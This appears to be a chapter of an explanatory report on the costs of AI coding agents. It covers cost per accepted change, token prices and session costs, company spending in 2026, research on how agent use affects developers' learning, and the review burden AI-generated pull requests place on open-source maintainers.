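Companies that describe a large rewrite usually say what they paid for the AI, but this is often the smaller part of the cost. Developers also have to review the agent's changes, including the ones they reject, and repair any faults that get through. To compare an agent with a person, a team has to divide the total cost by the number of changes it keeps.

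### The cost of an accepted change

A simple formula gives the average:

```
cost per accepted change
    = (agent charge + cost of review) / acceptance rate
      + chance of a fault × cost of repair
```

Dividing by the acceptance rate spreads the cost of rejected attempts over the accepted ones. If the team accepts half of the agent's changes, it pays for two runs and two reviews for each change it keeps. Only accepted changes reach customers, so the repair cost isn't divided.

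As an illustration, suppose a run costs $5 and reviewing the result takes a developer half an hour, at $100 an hour. The team accepts 60% of the changes, and one in ten accepted changes later needs a $400 repair. The average cost per accepted change is (5 + 50) / 0.6 + 0.1 × 400, or about $132.

A person who does the same job in two hours costs $200, plus $50 for the same review. If their work has a 7% chance of needing the repair, that adds an expected $28, for a total of $278. The agent's higher chance of a fault is consistent with the 46% higher rate of bug fixes that Xia and Miller found in agent-written lines, although they couldn't separate the agent's effect from the task's. The comparison slightly favours the person because it assumes reviewers always accept the person's first version.

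In this example, the agent costs less than half as much as the person. Each attempt costs $55, and each accepted change saves $238 (the person's $278 minus $40 for expected repairs). The agent pays for itself if the team accepts more than 55/238, or about 23%, of its changes.

A rejected job still has to be done, and an agent that has failed once will often fail again. If a person takes over after one rejected attempt, the average cost per job is 55 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 278, or about $190. The saving falls from $146 to $88, but the break-even rate is still 23%.

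The answer can change if any one of the numbers is much worse.

| Change to the example | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| None | $132 | $278 |
| The team accepts only 20% of the agent's changes | $315 | $278 |
| The agent's changes take 90 minutes to review | $298 | $278 |
| A repair costs $8,000 | $892 | $810 |
| A run costs $100 | $290 | $278 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the person becomes cheaper than the agent once the agent's changes take more than about 83 minutes to review, a repair costs more than about $5,300, or a run costs more than about $93. Longer reviews are the most likely of these in ordinary work, since review times rose by about half at firms that adopted agents. Expensive repairs are a risk in code that handles payments or personal data, where a slightly higher chance of a fault can cost more than the agent saves.

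### What the formula leaves out

The $5 charge doesn't include the time a developer spends writing the request. Adding ten minutes for that would raise the agent's cost to about $159 and the break-even rate to 30%. Bhati lists other costs that rarely appear on the AI bill, such as security scans, the computers that run the tests, and the systems that record what agents do.

The formula also leaves out waiting time. If the discount fault loses the shop $500 a day, a fix that an agent finishes tonight may be worth far more than one a person starts next week, as long as review doesn't delay it.

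The formula also assumes that somebody would otherwise do the work. Suppose correcting an awkward layout on the receipt page is worth $200 to the shop. The fix isn't worth making at $278 without the agent, but at $132 with it, the shop comes out $68 ahead. The agent saves no labour here, and its value is the $200 improvement minus the $132 cost. Such work seems to be common. In a survey at JetBrains, technical staff reported in 58% of their evaluations of coding agents that the agent had enabled work they would otherwise have skipped (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*). But 59% of the answers on what the week's tasks had achieved included experiments and learning that hadn't yet brought tangible value, so a team shouldn't assume that all this extra work is worth its cost.

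### What a run costs

AI companies charge businesses mainly by the token, with different rates for new input, input re-read from the cache, and output. The table shows prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and OpenAI's price list.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
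| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

In the nine-call repair of the shopping app's discount, the agent sent the model 156,000 tokens, about 21,000 of them new and 135,000 repeated. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens, the repair would cost 28 cents at Fable 5.2's prices: 17 cents for the new input, 3 cents for the cached input and 8 cents for the output. Without caching, it would cost $1.33. Some providers charge extra to store text in the cache, and OpenAI doubles its input prices for very long prompts.

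Sessions vary widely in cost. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers, including their own everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, up to June 2026. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61, but the average was $9.70 because a few sessions were extremely long. One in a hundred cost more than $178. A single request cost $1.01 on average. The average session cost is the figure to use for budgeting, because a team that used the median would expect only about 6% of its real bill.

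Re-reading earlier text from the cache made up 59.5% of the cost, and the model's output 11.2%. The cache expires, so when a developer returned to a long session after a break, the provider often had to reprocess the whole history at full price. Starting a new session for a new task avoids paying for history that the agent no longer needs.

The cost of a particular task is hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified four times. For the same model and task, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' forecasts of their own token use were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Experts' estimates of difficulty weren't much better, since about 7% of the tasks they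 expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

The most expensive runs were no more successful than the others, and they involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The models also generally used more tokens on tasks that none of them could solve. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may stop sooner, but a spending limit for each run is still an easy precaution. Developers can also use it to notice when a task needs a clearer request.

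Lower token prices don't always reduce the bill. Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. But engineers at JetBrains used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with a newly released model. With that increase, the bill would rise by about 16% despite a 20% price cut. Agarwal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which removing 38% of the text that tools returned to the agent raised the cost by 7%, because the agent took extra steps to recover the missing information.

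### What companies spent in 2026

For a typical developer, the charges are small compared with a salary. In its guide to managing costs, Anthropic puts the average for businesses using Claude Code at about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, with 90% of users below $30 a day. An earlier version of the guide, *Manage costs effectively*, gave $6 a day. A developer whose time costs $100 an hour has to save two and a half hours a month to cover $250 in monthly agent charges.

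The firms most committed to AI spend around $7,500 per employee per month on it, according to research by the payments company Ramp reported in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). At $100 an hour, that would pay for 75 hours of work, or nearly half a working month. An Nvidia vice president says in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) that computing costs his team far more than its staff do. But the team researches deep learning, so its computing bill probably includes much more than coding agents.

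Early in 2026 some companies encouraged employees to spend more on tokens. Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, a Meta employee built a similar ranking of colleagues, and Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets. Uber then used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and shipped features "is not there yet", and the company limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar limits at Meta and AT&T. Amazon and Meta have dropped their rankings.

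The JetBrains study is the best evidence on whether higher spending goes with more output. In it, Agarwal and colleagues linked the token use of 404 engineers to their commits over five weeks in the summer of 2026. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers near the top of the range used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those near the bottom.

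If the 10% figure reflected cause and effect, extra commits would cost much more than the average one. Suppose an engineer makes 40 commits a month with $200 of tokens, or $5 per commit. Another $200 would bring four more, at $50 each. A team deciding whether to raise its budget should therefore look at what the last few hundred dollars bought, not at the average. But the engineers chose their own spending, so the figure may not be causal, and commits leave out much of what they used agents for. In 89% of the evaluations by technical staff, the evaluator had used the agent that week for something besides coding, such as research or planning.

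Limits on spending also reduce useful work. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, but only 36% of their spending didn't vary with their commits, compared with about half for other engineers. A limit on each person's spending would mainly affect this group. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that companies first try shortening the text sent to the agent and using cheaper models for routine work.

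A large percentage increase in spending can be a small amount of money if spending started low. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with no token limits that set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer and nearly reached it within ten months. Spending rose at least twentyfold during the rollout, but few engineers used the tools at the start. An increase from $10 to $200 a month per engineer, for example, would be a bargain if output really doubled. The bigger concern may be that each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests.

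### The cost in understanding

Developers used to learn how a program worked partly by writing it. If an agent writes the code, they may save time today but take longer to review the next change or find the next fault. In the first example, an extra hour understanding unfamiliar code would raise the cost of a repair from $400 to $500, but would add only $10 to the agent's average cost. The loss could be much larger if there were an emergency and nobody on the team understood the code.

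Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial for Anthropic's fellowship programme to test how AI affects learning (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

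The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. They weren't clearly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

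| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

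The table suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but the groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in the library.

The trial measured what participants remembered about one library, Trio, after less than an hour, when they had instructions to finish as fast as possible. It doesn't show that AI makes people slower and less capable, though many readers took it as proof of that, a conclusion Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation?* It also can't show whether participants would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work, or whether experienced developers lose skills they already have.

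The assistant was also a chatbot, which requires more involvement from the user than an agent does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, its users did only slightly better, although they had started with more complete programs. They did worse than chatbot users who had the same level of initial success.

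Students with stronger programming knowledge understood their code better in both groups. But with the agent, beginners handed in work as accurate as stronger students did, so a manager who sees only the finished code might not notice who understands it. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model. A better model wouldn't necessarily help people understand more, since it would give them even less reason to read the code.

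Other research suggests that effort matters more for learning than how often people use AI. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who put more of their own effort into the puzzles improved more, while how often they asked AI for help made no clear difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among users who had reached elite competitions. Those competitors may use AI differently, but they could also differ from other users in many other ways.

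Developers who supervise agents may need different skills from those who write code by hand. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because remembering exact syntax matters less when AI can supply it. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which they consider necessary for checking an agent's work, and the AI group still did worse. Different skills may well be enough, but developers still have to learn them, and these experiments give little reason to expect that they will do so just by accepting an agent's output. A team could have newer developers explain each change before it is merged, or do some of the repairs themselves, and count that time as training.

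### When volunteers pay for the review

Inside a firm, the same budget usually pays for the agent and the reviewer. In an open-source project, a contributor can spend $5 on an agent run and leave a volunteer maintainer with a review that takes $50 worth of time. If the project accepts one such change in ten, each accepted change costs contributors $50 and maintainers $500 worth of time. Contributors have little reason to stop, because maintainers bear most of the cost.

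Developers call low-quality work produced in bulk with AI "slop". *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes many projects receiving AI-generated contributions faster than they can review them. Most of the evidence is developers' own accounts, and measurements of the hours lost are harder to find. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,154 posts about slop on Reddit and Hacker News, in which the burden on reviewers was one of three main themes.

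Projects including Linux, Fedora and LLVM have responded with written rules on AI, few of which ban it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% allowed or encouraged AI-written code, 14.9% prohibited it and 48.8% required contributors to disclose it. The most common measures against slop were closing pull requests quickly, banning users and refusing work from fully autonomous agents.

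A disclosure rule works only if contributors follow it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that contributors had flagged only 0.4% of the pull requests it examined as AI-generated. GitHub now lets maintainers limit how many open pull requests each user may have, or turn pull requests off completely. A limit reduces the number of reviews without anyone having to prove that AI wrote the code, but it also restricts productive contributors.

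*You can contribute if you* (2026) proposes the principle that using AI must not shift an unreasonable share of the checking, debugging or later upkeep onto maintainers. In practice, a contributor to the shopping app's code would have to run the tests, read the whole change and be able to answer questions about it before asking anyone else to look at it. That would return much of the reviewing work to the person who chose to use the agent.

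The paper also warns that AI may bypass the learning and trust-building through which contributors become maintainers. Reviewing a beginner's flawed pull request used to be worthwhile partly because the beginner might learn from the comments and later review other people's work. If the beginner pastes the comments into an agent and submits the result, the maintainer spends the same time but may not gain a future colleague. It isn't yet clear whether the new policies reduce low-quality contributions, or how many honest newcomers they discourage.
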